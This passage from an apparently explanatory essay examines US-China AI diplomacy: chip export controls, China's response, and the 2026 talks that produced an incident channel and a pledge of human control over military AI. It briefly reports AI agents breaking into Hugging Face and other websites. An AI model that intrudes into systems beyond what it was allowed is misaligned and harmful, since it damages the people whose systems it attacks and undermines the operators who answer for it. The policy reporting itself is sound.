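The leader would probably offer something unlike a nuclear treaty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are so alike that checking a limit on one would mean searching through a country's military and economic secrets. They propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, perhaps with watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join to keep access to profitable markets. This would require much less access to a secure lab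 than a treaty on AI development would.

### How China responded to chip controls

American chip controls, like lab security, deny China something it would otherwise use to catch up. China's response to the controls gives some idea of what it might do if it could no longer steal models.

China started building its own chip industry before the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its main industrial plan and a large state fund for chips years earlier. Despite that spending, Chinese companies can't get the machines that print the most advanced chips or make enough of the fast memory that AI needs. Executives at Chinese labs say a shortage of computing power holds them back. So the controls seem to have slowed China more than they spurred it on, though Anthropic chose this evidence and has long supported the controls.

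But China may now prefer making its own chips to buying American ones. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to build its own. He thought it was probably many years behind, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right about the reason, China is accepting slower progress now so that America has less power over it later. A secure lead would give America less leverage in negotiations with a country that had done this.

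On 16 November America tightened the controls again. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the new rule requires licences to ship advanced chips to five countries, including Malaysia and Thailand, where Chinese companies could use them in data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Two days later, President Xi Jinping welcomed Trump at the airport in Shenzhen, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power.

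Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, attributed the warmth to China's need to stop a "spiral of additional export controls". Her explanation supports Anthropic's claim that an advantage gives America leverage. China had leverage too, because its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and other critical minerals to America was about to expire.

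China wants the controls relaxed, so America would have to give up some of its lead in chips to get much in return. HeadTopics cites American reports that Trump had put off tougher limits. When reporters asked him about his officials' disagreements over China, he said, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." He also suggested that America could sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the best.

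### The talks of 2026

Xi and President Biden had already agreed in 2024 that humans, not AI, must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little followed until 2026.

| Date | What had happened shortly before | What the two governments did |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Anthropic had withheld Mythos because of its hacking skills | Agreed to start talks on AI |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face | Held the first talks, then announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents |
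| November 2026 | America had tightened its chip controls | Agreed that humans should take part in major military decisions |

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the arrangement announced in September the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese government called it the "AI Dialogue". Before the November meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release.

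The November agreement is hard to assess. Bessent announced it in a television interview, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in none of the written statements from the meeting. Neither government had explained how anyone would verify it, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

### What brought them to talk

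The size of America's lead doesn't explain why the talks began in 2026. By Epoch AI's measure, Chinese models had been about seven months behind on average since 2023. Kimi K3, which made China look unusually close, came out in July, two months after the governments agreed to talk.

Frightening events match the timing of the talks better. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Bessent said in May that the aim was "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The channel for incidents came after the attack on Hugging Face. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an AI agent breaking into websites in either country was a likely reason to use it.

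Bessent's aim in May also means that some lab security serves both countries. America and China can both want to keep models away from criminals and terrorists, even while China tries to steal them for itself.

But Mythos was a sign of America's lead as well as a danger. Anthropic quotes a Chinese security analyst who compared China to people sharpening swords while the other side had a Gatling gun. The Chinese government may have wanted talks partly because it had no model like Mythos.

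Trade is another explanation for the talks. The first AI talks took place during the eighth round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), and both presidents were trying to preserve a trade truce. They might have added AI to the agenda regardless of what happened in the labs. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP in May that keeping chip exports out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere. That might help the two sides agree on safety, but America would be unable to bargain with its chips in those talks.

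The United States, which leads in AI, was more reluctant than China to accept actual limits. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi called for safeguards at the White House in September, while Trump resisted. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump wanted to preserve America's lead. The case against a safe lead predicts this resistance, but one president's views are weak evidence about leaders in general. Xi also had less to lose, since a limit on the most advanced models would restrict American companies first.

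Neither government has so far agreed to anything that would weaken its position in the race. Like the 1963 hotline, a channel for incidents is useful whether the leader is one month or two years ahead. McGuire thought the modest results in September might already be close to the most the two governments could agree to, given their relationship.

On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said America was not seeking the "strangulation of China" but would insist on a favourable balance of power in the region. Trump and Xi were due to meet again within days. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) adds that the two countries' armed forces were still working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, and that disagreements within the American government had slowed it. An agreement to limit AI development would require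 far more of both countries.
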